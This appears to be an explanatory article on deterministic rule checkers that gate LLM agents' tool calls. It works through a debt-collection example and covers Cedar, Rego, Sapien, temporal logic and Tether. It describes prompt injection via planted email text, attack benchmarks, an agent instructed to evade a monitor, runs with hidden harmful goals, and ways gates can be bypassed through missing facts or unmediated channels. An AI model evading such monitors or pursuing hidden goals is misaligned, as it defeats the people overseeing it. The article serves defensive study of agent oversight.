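# Checking Language-Model Agents Against Encoded Rules at Runtime

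## How a language model is paired with a rule checker

A language model writes text one token, or small piece, at a time. When software connects the model to tools such as a telephone line, a payment system or a customer database, the model becomes an agent, and its text triggers actions. Organisations that deploy agents are subject to their own rules and the law, but models do not reliably follow either. A runtime checker is a program that tests a model's output against a machine-readable version of those rules before the output takes effect. The checker is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same verdict for the same output, rules and facts.

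The language model proposes an answer and the rule checker verifies it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for this division using Sudoku, where checking a filled grid is quick but finding one can take an exponential search. SATNet, a neural network trained on the puzzle, reached 98.3% accuracy on puzzles like those in its training set but 3.2% on puzzles with fewer given digits. They also argue that even a model that is right 99.9% of the time gives no assurance about a particular grid, because accuracy describes performance over many puzzles. Checking the grid provides that assurance. Sudoku is easier to check than most statutes, however, because its rules are complete and nobody disputes how to apply them.

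### The parts of the system

An agent proposes an action through a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a number to dial and a time to dial it. The model cannot run the tool itself, so a surrounding program reads the request and runs it. Designers can put a checker, called a gate, at that hand-over. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a common form, the blocking hook, in which the agent framework halts at every tool call until the policy decision comes back, and lists working hooks in products such as Cursor, Claude Code and LangChain. Because the hook belongs to the framework, tricking the model into requesting a forbidden call does not by itself get the call past the check. Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, places the gate further from the model. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*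 describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools that blocks every call no policy permits.

The gate then needs facts to determine the value of each named condition, or predicate, that a rule tests, such as "the consumer has consented". In one AWS example, a rule allows a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the tool call that the model wrote. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's turns in the conversation, never from the model's own claims. *VeriGuard* (2025) instead uses a language model to read the agent's data and fill in the policy's arguments, because the data may be unstructured and extraction by fixed code would be rigid.

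The encoded rules are an executable version of a policy document, such as a statute, a contract or a company handbook. People write them by hand or have a model draft them, in ordinary code, formal logic or a dedicated policy language such as Cedar, which AWS uses. The engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. Some engines judge each request by itself, while others keep a record of what has already happened. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a policy into an automaton, which moves from state to state as events occur. The agent framework consults the automaton twice for each tool call. Before the call, one function checks whether the call is allowed given the history so far, without changing the state. After the tool returns, another function records the result and advances the state.

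A rule checker can do more than allow or deny a call. The gate in *Agentao* (2026) has three outcomes: allow, deny, and prompt, which asks for confirmation. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) also lets the gate change a call's arguments and then run it. When Sapien refuses a call, it returns a message identifying the failed argument and the predicate it failed, which the agent can use on its next attempt.

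### Three places to check

A checker can also work earlier, while the model is still generating text. In constrained decoding, a program determines before each token which tokens could still lead to an output that fits a grammar or schema, and blocks the rest. A request to place a call will then always contain a well-formed number and a time, but the schema cannot determine whether the consumer is asleep at that time.

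The checker can also run on a finished answer, as Amazon's commercial answer checker does. If a chatbot writes that a customer's ticket is refundable, a program tests that claim against the refund policy before the customer reads it. Because the answer is prose, some component, usually another model, must first translate it into logic. A tool call is the easiest of the three to test because its arguments are already labelled, but a gate on tool calls covers only actions. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude rules about what an agent may say from the scope of their gate.

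The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the prompt, but nothing then enforces it. The instruction is only part of the text that influences the model, and an attacker can plant competing instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Yu and colleagues gave an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model an airline's policy in its prompt and no other safeguard. Of the agent's calls that changed a booking or other record, 66.3% violated the policy as the researchers had encoded it. The figure falls to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of a single clause, about confirmation.

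A second model acting as judge stands outside the agent and can block a call. It can also read a whole dialogue, including its tone, so it can apply rules that nobody has managed to reduce to predicates. But its verdicts come from the same sort of process as the agent's proposals, with the same exposure to misleading text, and it adds delay. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such judge, PolicyGuard, it lengthened the average simulation by 74% and made 347 model calls over 250 simulations. Their own gate, which they were comparing with this rival design, decides in microseconds without any model calls. The results in *ToolGuardian* (2026) are more favorable to judges, at least to one that received tidied-up facts, explicit guidance and a fixed output format instead of raw code.

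### A debt-collection agent under Regulation F

Suppose a US collection agency uses an agent to telephone consumers about their debts. Regulation F (12 CFR 1006), the federal rule on debt collection, governs those calls. The government's online edition of its regulations, in eCFR's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection* and the sections that follow, includes these four rules, current as of 18 August 2026:

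- A collector must not contact a consumer before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. local time at the consumer's location, unless the collector knows of circumstances that make such a time convenient.
- A collector must not contact a consumer at any other time that it knows or should know is inconvenient to that consumer. The consumer's prior consent, given directly to the collector, lifts this ban and the one on hours, as does a court's permission.
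- A collector must not call repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. The law presumes compliance if the collector calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven consecutive days, and not within seven days of a conversation about it. Calls beyond either limit create a presumption of violation.
- A collector must provide "validation information", such as the amount of the debt and how to dispute it. It can do so in its first communication with the consumer, or send a notice within five days of that communication.

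The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official comments on the regulation complicate the third rule. According to CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, seven calls in a single day may rebut the presumption of compliance, and a call that another law requires may rebut the presumption of violation. A gate that simply blocks the eighth call therefore encodes a company's cautious reading of the rule, which itself depends on intent.

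Suppose the agent proposes a call at 10:30 a.m. Eastern on a Thursday. The consumer has a mobile number with an Eastern area code and a home address in the Pacific time zone. The gate intercepts the request and looks up both facts. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1006.6*, a collector with such conflicting location information complies if it calls at a time that is convenient in both places, here between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern. The engine denies the call and gives the reason, and the agent tries again with 1 p.m. Eastern.

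This time the hours rule passes. The frequency rule passes too, because the call log shows no recent conversation and six unanswered calls since Monday, which would make this the seventh call. But the creditor's file contains a note that the consumer "cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays" until the end of the year. Under the CFPB comment, a collector holding such a note knows or should know that Thursdays are inconvenient. The gate blocks the call only if someone has converted the note into a field that the engine can read; otherwise the agent places the call.

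If the gate stops the call and the agent moves it to Friday at 1 p.m., the call passes all three tests. The gate cannot update its count until the telephone system reports whether the call connected, because calls that fail to connect do not count towards the seven. If the agent leaves only a "limited-content message", a voicemail with a few permitted items such as a greeting and suggested times to reply, the call counts towards the seven. But CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* treat the message as an attempt to communicate, not a communication, so it should not start the five-day clock for the validation notice. A conversation about the debt does start the clock. Unless the agent gives the validation information during that conversation, the notice still has to be sent, and the agent might never send it. The gate cannot catch this omission because it checks only proposed actions, so another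 component has to track the deadline.

### Three links that can fail

The encoded rules may not match the policy document. If an engineer ties the calling hours to the area code alone, the rule runs without error but lets the agent call a Californian with an out-of-state number at 5 a.m. This is a missed violation, an approval of something the document forbids. A false block is a refusal of something the document permits. Yu and colleagues found an extreme false block among rules that a model had extracted. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could start. *ToolGuardian* warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because the engine will repeat either mistake every time.

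Correct rules can also be applied to wrong facts. A consumer does not have to use the word "inconvenient" to restrict when a collector may call. In one of the CFPB examples, the consumer says "I am busy" and, when asked, rules out 3 to 5 p.m. on weekdays and the whole weekend. The collector must respect those times from then on, so some component has to extract them from the conversation and set the predicate. Similarly, consent given to the original creditor does not carry over to the collector. If a model finds "consumer consented" in the file and marks the predicate true, the checker will miss a violation even though its rule is correct. Some legal terms also have what philosophers of law call open texture, which means that it is unsettled whether they apply to certain cases. In those cases, even a careful person may not know which value to enter. Kong and colleagues describe the same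 weakness in a far simpler setting. NeurASP reads images of digits with a neural network and solves the Sudoku with logic. Its solutions satisfy every constraint on the digits as it read them, and its remaining errors are misread digits.

An action may also never reach the checker. Security engineers have long required "complete mediation", meaning that every access passes through the check. AWS applies its policies to all tool traffic routed through its gateway, which leaves open what happens to traffic that takes another route. If the debt-collection agent can also send text messages by running commands on a computer, a gate on the dialler does not cover them. The telephone call itself has a larger gap, because Regulation F also restricts what the agent says after the gate has approved the dialling. For example, it forbids a collector to make empty threats of arrest, which a gate that checks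 only tool calls cannot detect.

### From the British Nationality Act to agents

Programs that apply encoded law are much older than language models. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". Under their first version of section 1(1), a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom, on or after the date the Act came into force, to a parent who at that time was a citizen or settled in the country. They wrote the rules by hand and by trial and error, because later sections of the Act kept forcing them to revise rules they had already written. For example, section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents later marry, so they had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule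 that mentioned a parent.

A person supplied the facts. The program ran inside APES, software that asked the user whenever a rule needed information it did not have. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot* calls this method query-the-user. For vague conditions, the researchers chose the simplest treatment available. The program assumed that the condition held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character," so whoever read the answer still had to judge Peter's character.

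The type of engine has changed much less than the work around it. The 1986 program could not act, and only gave a qualified answer to a person who had typed in the facts of the case. In an agent, a model proposes the action, and in designs like *VeriGuard* a model also supplies the facts. Yu and colleagues and AWS have a model draft the rules as well. An engine that needs a definite value for "good character" will now get one, and no person reads the result to notice that it depends on that value being right.

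Different kinds of evidence apply to different parts of this process. Formal analysis can prove things about the encoded rules for every possible request, such as that two of them conflict, but it cannot show that the rules match the law or that the facts are true. Experiments on single components, such as translating a policy into code or deciding whether a predicate holds, measure how often one component fails when researchers hold the others constant. Trials of whole agents, with and without a checker, measure how many violations the checker prevents and how much legitimate work it refuses on one benchmark's tasks and rules. A trial that scores an agent only against the encoded rules will miss any requirement that nobody encoded, and finding those requirements takes an audit of what the rules cover. Records of deployed systems show how checkers perform with real customers and real rules,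 to the extent that the companies running them publish this information.

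## Formal analysis: rules that judge one action at a time

Some rules depend only on the proposed action and the facts at that moment. For example, checking the ban on debt-collection calls before 8 a.m. requires the time and the consumer's location, but no record of previous calls. Engineers had already designed languages for such rules for use in access control, the part of computer security that determines who may open or change what. A gate can use these languages by treating each tool call as a request for access.

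Many programmers write access checks into the application itself. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that it is easy to drop a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly in such code, and hard for an auditor to find the rules in it. Policy-as-code instead puts the rules in separate files, in a language made for them, and the application calls an engine for each decision. The paper introduces Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. Its designers have published an exact definition of how it reaches a decision, and proofs about that definition.

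### How Cedar decides a request

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who wants to act), the action, the resource (what they want to act on) and the context, a record of other facts such as the time. When the debt-collection agent proposes a call at 10:30 a.m. Eastern on a Thursday in July, the gate might send this request:

```
principal: Agent::"collector"
action:    Action::"placeCall"
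resource:  Consumer::"C-1041"
context:   { now: datetime("2026-07-09T14:30:00Z") }
```

The time is in UTC, which is four hours ahead of Eastern time in summer. The engine also receives stored data about the principal and the resource, such as the consumer's time zone.

Each Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`. Next comes the scope, which can limit the rule to certain principals, actions or resources. Conditions may follow. The rule applies if the scope matches, every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining the rules:

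1. If any forbid rule applies, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule applies, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Under the last step, which engineers call default deny, an agent cannot use a new tool until a permit rule covers it. The first step lets a compliance officer write a prohibition without reading the permit rules, because no permit rule, present or future, can override it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the engine checks only whether any forbid rule applies and whether any permit rule does.

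### The calling-hours rule

Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the proposal to add dates and times to the language, includes a rule that limits access to certain hours of the user's local time. The same pattern works for the calling hours:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"collector",
  action == Action::"placeCall",
  resource is Consumer
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"placeCall",
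  resource is Consumer
)
when {
  context.now.offset(resource.utcOffset).toTime() < duration("8h") ||
  context.now.offset(resource.utcOffset).toTime() > duration("21h")
};
```

The first rule lets the agent telephone consumers. The second shifts the current time by the consumer's offset from UTC, discards the date, and compares the result with 8 hours and 21 hours after midnight. The symbol `||` means "or". Suppose the collector knows that the consumer is at her Pacific address, where the summer offset is minus seven hours. Leaving Regulation F's other rules aside, the engine treats the agent's two attempts as follows:

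| Proposed call | Consumer's local time | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:30 a.m. Eastern (14:30 UTC) | 7:30 a.m. | applies | applies | Deny |
| 1 p.m. Eastern (17:00 UTC) | 10 a.m. | applies | does not apply | Allow |

### An exception to the prohibition

Suppose the consumer, during an afternoon call, asks the collector to ring at 7:30 the next morning. Her consent lifts Regulation F's ban on calls at that hour, as a court's permission would. Adding a second permit rule, for calls outside normal hours to consumers who have agreed to the time, would have no effect. The forbid rule would still apply at 7:30, so the engine would stop at step 1 and falsely block the call, however many permit rules applied.

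The exception has to go into the prohibition's own text, after the `when` condition:

```
unless { context.consumerConsented || context.courtPermitted }
```

In the regulation, one paragraph of exceptions applies to several prohibitions. According to the eCFR text, consent also lifts the bans on contacting consumers at an inconvenient place, at a workplace where the employer prohibits it, or when the collector knows that an attorney represents them. In Cedar, each of those forbid rules needs its own copy of the `unless` clause, and an engineer who forgets one creates another false block. Some logics let one rule override another, so an exception can remain a separate rule, as it is in the regulation.

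The engineer could also drop the forbid rule and have the permit rule allow a call only if the local time is between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. or the consumer has consented. Default deny would block all other calls. But this works only while no other permit rule allows those calls. If a colleague adds a broad permit rule to test the dialler, calls at 5 a.m. without consent will go through.

### When a fact is missing

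Suppose the gate has no record of whether the consumer consented and leaves `consumerConsented` out of the request. At 7:30 a.m. the `when` condition is true, so the engine evaluates the `unless` clause, where the missing field causes an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so it skips the prohibition. The permit rule still applies, and the agent places the call. Cedar's page on data types similarly warns that after an arithmetic overflow, a forbid rule "might unexpectedly fail to block access".

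Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any rule fails, but decided against it because one faulty rule added to a hundred correct ones could shut down a working application. A debt collector might prefer the shutdown to a series of illegal calls. The engine reports which rules failed along with its decision, so the gate can refuse any call for which a rule failed.

A separate tool, the validator, can catch most of these errors before anyone uses the rules. It compares each rule with a schema, which lists the fields that each kind of request and resource has. If a field is optional, the rule must first confirm that the field exists, using the operator `has`, which Cedar's page on operators describes. The validator does not check whether the rule behaves sensibly when the field is absent. An engineer could begin the calling-hours condition with `resource has utcOffset &&`, where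 `&&` means "and". This passes validation, but the prohibition does not apply to consumers without a recorded UTC offset, so the agent may call them at any hour. The engineer needs another forbid rule that blocks calls to those consumers.

### Why Cedar has no general loops and no clock

Cedar rules have no general loops, so every evaluation ends, and most operators take the same short time whatever the input. Rules also cannot change any data, so evaluating one cannot alter the facts for the next. Both restrictions also keep the rules simple enough for a program to translate them into logical formulas and analyse them.

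Cedar has no clock for the same reason. The designers rejected a `currentTime()` function because two uses of it in one rule could return different values, and the logic behind the analysis cannot represent such a function. The gate therefore has to supply the time, as AWS does with a field named `context.system.now`. The designers also left out time zones, which change often and would have made the analysis they wanted impossible, so the calling-hours rule uses a stored offset. Cedar also cannot compute the day of the week. To respect a note that the consumer "cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays", the gate must work out the day at the consumer's location and pass it in.

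Every precomputed fact moves part of the rule out of Cedar and into the surrounding program. At the extreme, the program could pass in a single field such as `context.isWorkingHours`. The Cedar rule would then be very short, but an auditor reading it would not learn what the working hours are. The datetime proposal raises this objection to the workarounds Cedar's users had relied on.

### What the analyser can prove

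The engine evaluates one request at a time, whereas Cedar's analyser covers all possible requests. The analyser replaces particular facts, such as the time or a consumer's offset, with unknowns and translates the rules into a formula about them. It then passes this to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once.

To compare two versions of a rule set, the analyser uses the solver to search for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If the solver finds one, the analyser presents it as a counterexample. If none exists, the versions are equivalent for every request that fits the schema. Ordinary tests can show this only for the requests tested.

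*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts Cedar rules, and it expresses these questions in terms of sets. Let sem(P) be the set of requests that the rule set P permits. Two versions P₁ and P₂ are equivalent if sem(P₁) = sem(P₂). A revision grants nothing new if sem(P_new) ⊆ sem(P_old), meaning that the old version already permitted everything the new one permits. If sem(P) is empty, the rules block every request.

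AWS gives several examples of mistakes that the analyser detects:

- A permit rule for refunds requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. No request can meet that condition, and the author meant "or".
- A permit rule for bulk discounts accepts orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100 items, which is every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The permit rule never takes effect. The useless permit rule for early-morning calls has the same fault.
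- A discount rule excludes limited-edition products. A revision excludes them only when the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

The calling-hours rule offers a subtler case when, as in the CFPB's comment, the consumer might be in more than one time zone. An engineer might store the most westerly and most easterly offsets and write this condition for the prohibition:

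```
context.now.offset(resource.westOffset).toTime() < duration("8h") ||
context.now.offset(resource.eastOffset).toTime() > duration("21h")
```

This prohibition allows calls from midnight to 3 a.m. Eastern, although it seems to block any call before 8 a.m. in the west or after 9 p.m. in the east. At 1 a.m. Eastern, for example, it is 10 p.m. Pacific. The western time is not before 8 a.m. and the eastern time is not after 9 p.m., so the agent may call. Tests at 7 a.m., noon and 10 p.m. Eastern would all give the right answer. A longer version that checks both limits in both time zones closes the gap, and an equivalence check would report that the two versions differ and give an example. The check requires someone to have written the longer version, and a person still has to decide which version is right.

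Cutler and colleagues describe the translation into formulas as sound, complete and decidable. When two versions are compared, soundness means that the analyser never misses a difference, and completeness means that it never reports a false one. Decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer. Completeness and decidability conflicted over Cedar's groups, which can belong to other groups but never in a circle. A solver without this constraint could report a difference that arises only if teams A and B belong to each other, but applying the constraint to all possible groups would make the problem undecidable. The translation therefore applies it only to the finite set of groups and other entities that the rules in question can reach. On the paper's example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

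None of these analyses compares the rules with the policy document. If both versions of a rule take the consumer's time zone from the area code alone, the analyser will correctly report that they are equivalent. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music-sharing application in which band members may download their band's album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it. Later checks in their system cannot detect the error because they all use the same schema.

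### Proofs about Cedar itself

A gate also depends on the engine following its own definition. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the engine denies a request if any forbid rule applies or if no permit rule does. With a large rule set, the engine first selects the rules that could be relevant, and they proved that this selection never leaves out a rule that would apply. They also proved that a validated rule will not cause the kinds of error the validator is meant to exclude, as long as the data fit the schema. Work on the proofs exposed several bugs.

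The engine that applications run is a separate program, written in Rust. The team checks it against the Lean model by giving both programs the same randomly generated rules and requests and looking for disagreements. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) calls this approach verification-guided. Random testing of the Rust code had found nearly two dozen bugs by the time of the *Cedar* paper. The proofs therefore apply to the model, and the evidence that the Rust program behaves the same way comes from tests.

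The analyser needs its own proof of correctness, since a translation error could make the analyser report two different rule sets as equivalent. By 2024 Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct on paper and were still working on the proof in Lean. *SymCert* has since presented a translation verified in Lean, along with proofs for five analyses that AWS uses.

### Rego and Open Policy Agent

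Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine whose language, Rego, can express more than Cedar. Rego derives from Datalog, a relative of the Prolog that Sergot and colleagues used for the British Nationality Act. According to OPA's documentation, a Rego rule can read the clock and find the weekday in a named time zone such as America/New_York. For the calling-hours rule, the collector could store the name of the consumer's time zone and let OPA handle daylight saving. The rule about Tuesdays and Thursdays could compute the weekday from the clock. OPA also avoids one of the problems that Cedar's designers saw with letting rules read a clock, because repeated readings within one evaluation return the same value.

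People who write Rego policies decide how their rules combine. They can let an exception override a prohibition, which Cedar does not allow, but they have to write default deny into their rules.

This freedom makes analysis harder. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had a translation for SMT solvers that was sound, complete and decidable. Someone who revises a Rego rule set can test it on many requests, but lacks Cedar's general method for proving that the revision permits nothing new. The paper also reports that Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three example applications. Most of its authors worked at AWS, and the examples concerned access to things like shared documents and to-do lists, the kind of task Cedar was built for. For a gate on an agent, speed probably matters less than analysis, since the language model will usually take far longer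 than either engine.

### The guarantee and its conditions

A gate of this kind guarantees that no forbidden action runs, provided that every action passes through the gate and the rules and facts are right. This holds even when an attacker has misled the agent. The guarantee does not limit false blocks, since a gate that refused every call would satisfy it.

Security engineers have studied the first condition since the 1970s as the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass (a principle called complete mediation), impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. Cedar's restricted language and Lean proofs help with verification. The agent must have no way to switch off the gate or change its rules.

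Complete mediation also requires the check to cover the action as it finally runs. Suppose the gate approves a call at 8:58 p.m. and the dialler holds it in a queue until 9:05. The approval was correct when the gate gave it, but the delay makes the call illegal. The dialler has to submit the call to the gate again just before dialling.

The rules have to match the policy document, and the engine has to receive all of them. According to Cedar's documentation, an application with too many rules to load may have to select the relevant ones itself. If it leaves out a forbid rule, the engine will correctly apply an incomplete set of rules. The proof about selecting rules covers Cedar's own method, not one that an application's programmers invent.

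A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the facts it uses are wrong. If the consumer's file still contains the summer offset of minus seven hours in December, the gate will treat 7 a.m. Pacific as 8 a.m. and allow the call. Where a fact comes from matters too. The gate can rely on the telephone number that the model writes in a tool call because the dialler will use that same number. AWS's bulk-discount rule is less secure because a model that enters 50 for an order of five items will pass the check, unless the discount tool looks up the order itself.

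## Formal analysis: rules that depend on earlier events

Whether a call breaks the limit of seven calls in seven days depends on how many calls came before it. The eighth call can have the same phone number, arguments and time of day as the seventh, so an engine that checks one request at a time can apply the limit only if something else supplies the call history.

With Cedar, the surrounding program can supply information about earlier events as a fact. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar keeps no state and that people often pair it with a separate data store. In *OpenKedge* (2026), a system that controls the changes agents make to shared data, the program calculates how many seconds have passed since a person last edited a record. A Cedar rule then stops an agent with a low trust score from overwriting the record within an hour of that edit.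 A debt collector could similarly pass in the number of calls made over the past seven days. As with any precomputed fact, ordinary code would do most of the computation. Other engines let the rules do more of it.

### An automaton that advances with each call

A policy in *Sapien* is a pattern of permitted tool calls, written much like the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. A dot means "then", a plus sign between two calls means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". The pattern can also save the result of one call and test the arguments of later calls against it. Suppose a debt-collection agent has to telephone consumer C-1041 and log the outcome. A policy in this style might be:

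```
get_consumer(id="C-1041")@c . place_call(number=PREDICATE(on_file)) . log_outcome
```

Here `@c` saves the consumer's record, and `on_file` is a short Python function that looks for the proposed number in that record. The engine turns the pattern into an automaton with four states, numbered 0 to 3:

| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `place_call("555-0142")` | 0 | Deny: no lookup yet | 0 |
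| `get_consumer("C-1041")` | 0 | Allow, save the record | 1 |
| `place_call("555-0199")` | 1 | Deny: number not in the record | 1 |
| `place_call("555-0142")` | 1 | Allow | 2 |
| `place_call("555-0142")` | 2 | Deny: only logging remains | 2 |

Sometimes a call could belong to more than one part of the pattern. In one of *Sapien*'s examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and reply to a question from Bob, and each job starts with a search of the inbox. The first search could serve either job, so the engine keeps both possibilities. When the agent later forwards an email, only one possibility is consistent with that email being Acme's invoice, and the engine discards the other.

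A plain automaton could count to seven with a state for each call, but it could not drop a call from the count after seven days. Sapien can store call records with their dates, and a Python function can count the recent ones. However, each Sapien policy lasts for one task, so a policy created on Friday has no record of Monday's calls. The policy would have to make the agent fetch the call log first, and then check the proposed call against that log.

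Sapien also differs from a compliance checker in that a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. This keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in an email out of the policy, but the engine does not check whether the request itself is allowed. If an employee asks for a call at 5 a.m., the policy will allow it unless someone separately adds a rule about calling hours.

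*Sapien* tests security by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checks whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in settings such as banking and email, the policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks mostly used tools that the task required. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks on this benchmark, and the list ruled out 32.4%. On both benchmarks, most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was allowed to write.

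### Temporal logic over a log of events

Metric first-order temporal logic can express the seven-calls rule directly. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to earlier moments, "metric" that it can limit how long ago they were, and "first-order" that it can use variables such as "this consumer". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to agents. It uses MonPoly, an existing program that reads a log of events and reports every moment at which a formula is true. The formula describes the violation, so a report means the log breaks the rule.

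One of their formulas reports the third time that an agent operates the same device within six hours. The same pattern fits the calling limit, if the log gives each event a day number instead of an hour:

```
(n <- CNT s; p, d (ONCE[0,6] call(p, d, s))) AND n >= 8
```

The event `call(p, d, s)` records call number `s` to person `p` about debt `d`. `ONCE[0,6]` selects the calls made today or on the six days before, and `CNT` counts them separately for each person and debt. Suppose that the agent makes three calls on Monday and three on Wednesday:

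| Day | Proposed call | Calls in the window, including this one | MonPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday (day 4) | seventh | 7 | silent |
| Saturday (day 5) | eighth | 8 | reports a violation |
| Monday (day 7) | eighth, if the gate blocked Saturday's | 5 | silent |

By the second Monday, the three calls from the first Monday fall outside the window. The regulation also limits calls within seven days after a conversation, which requires a second formula that checks for a recent conversation about the same debt.

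The log must also distinguish proposed calls from completed ones. If a gate records Saturday's blocked attempt as a completed call, the count for the following week will be too high.

### Recursive rules that trace data

For some rules, the history that matters is where a piece of data came from. Suppose the agency forbids its agent to upload account data to outside websites. The agent could copy the data into a second file, copy that into a third, and upload the third. Datalog, the language from which Rego derives, can follow such a chain:

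```
tainted(X) :- confidential(X).
tainted(Y) :- copied(X, Y), tainted(X).
deny(Y)    :- upload(Y), tainted(Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The second rule is recursive, because it uses `tainted` to define `tainted`. Here is how it handles the agent's three steps:

1. `accounts.csv` is confidential, so the first rule marks it as tainted.
2. The agent copies `accounts.csv` to `notes.txt`, so the second rule marks `notes.txt`.
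3. The agent copies `notes.txt` to `summary.txt`, so the second rule marks `summary.txt` too.
4. The agent tries to upload `summary.txt`, and the third rule denies it.

FORGE, an agent checker, uses Datalog for rules about which actions led to which. Datalog allows recursion, so the same rule can cover one copy or a chain of fifty. Without recursion, the rule writer has to spell out each copy, and a chain longer than the rule covers gets past the check.

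These three rules don't account for the order of events. If the agent later overwrites `summary.txt` with public data, the old `copied` fact still marks the file as tainted and causes a false block. To prevent this, the log needs a separate name for each version of a file. Some Datalog-style languages also handle time. Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning* describes an operator for conditions that held continuously over a past period, such as the last 30 days.

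### Tether: labels that move with the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) traces data without searching the whole history. Its engine attaches a sensitivity label to every file and network address and updates the labels after each action. It also keeps a label for whatever the agent has read into its context, and records whether the agent has administrator privileges.

Tether is for agents that type commands into a computer, since a command's text may not reveal its effects. A command that runs a Python script, for example, could read or send almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests. It observes the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes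 permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload. The copy changes the report's label from public to sensitive, so the second upload fails. Labels carry over through any number of copies. But Tether's policy language has no counter or clock, so it cannot express the seven-calls rule or even the calling-hours rule.

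The engine and its policies are written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove properties that hold for every possible sequence of actions, however long. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties of the policy used in their tests, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context unless the agent started with secret data. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks them, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem.

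The proofs cover abstract actions only. If Tether misses a way of copying a file, the label will be wrong and the theorem will not prevent the upload. Early versions had such gaps, including one involving hard links (second names for the same file). Sistla and colleagues looked for gaps using randomly generated commands and an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

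They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software tasks, some with a hidden harmful goal. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in the test and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 17 of those 74, a broad search command had opened secret files, and Tether treated the agent as having read them. The perfect detection rate is less impressive because the test included only runs whose every action Tether could trace and model, and because the researchers had refined the policy by trying earlier drafts on benchmark runs. They also classified 28.2% of one benchmark's runs and 22.1% of the other's as impossible for any formal monitor to judge, because doing so requires understanding content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

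### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon's commercial gateway can also keep a history of events. Customers write rules about that history in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar that AWS released in late July 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's operators are based on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, the logic that MonPoly uses. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the gateway records each request and its outcome, and a rule can require an earlier event within a time window, count matching events, or add up their amounts.

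One of AWS's sample rules permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The equivalent for a telephone number would look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"placeCall", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"getConsumer"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.phone: context.input.phone
  }
};
```

The rule permits a call to a number if a consumer lookup through the same gateway returned that number within the last hour. Sapien's automaton made the same check. The check stops an agent from dialing a number it made up, but an agent that looks up the wrong consumer can still call that person.

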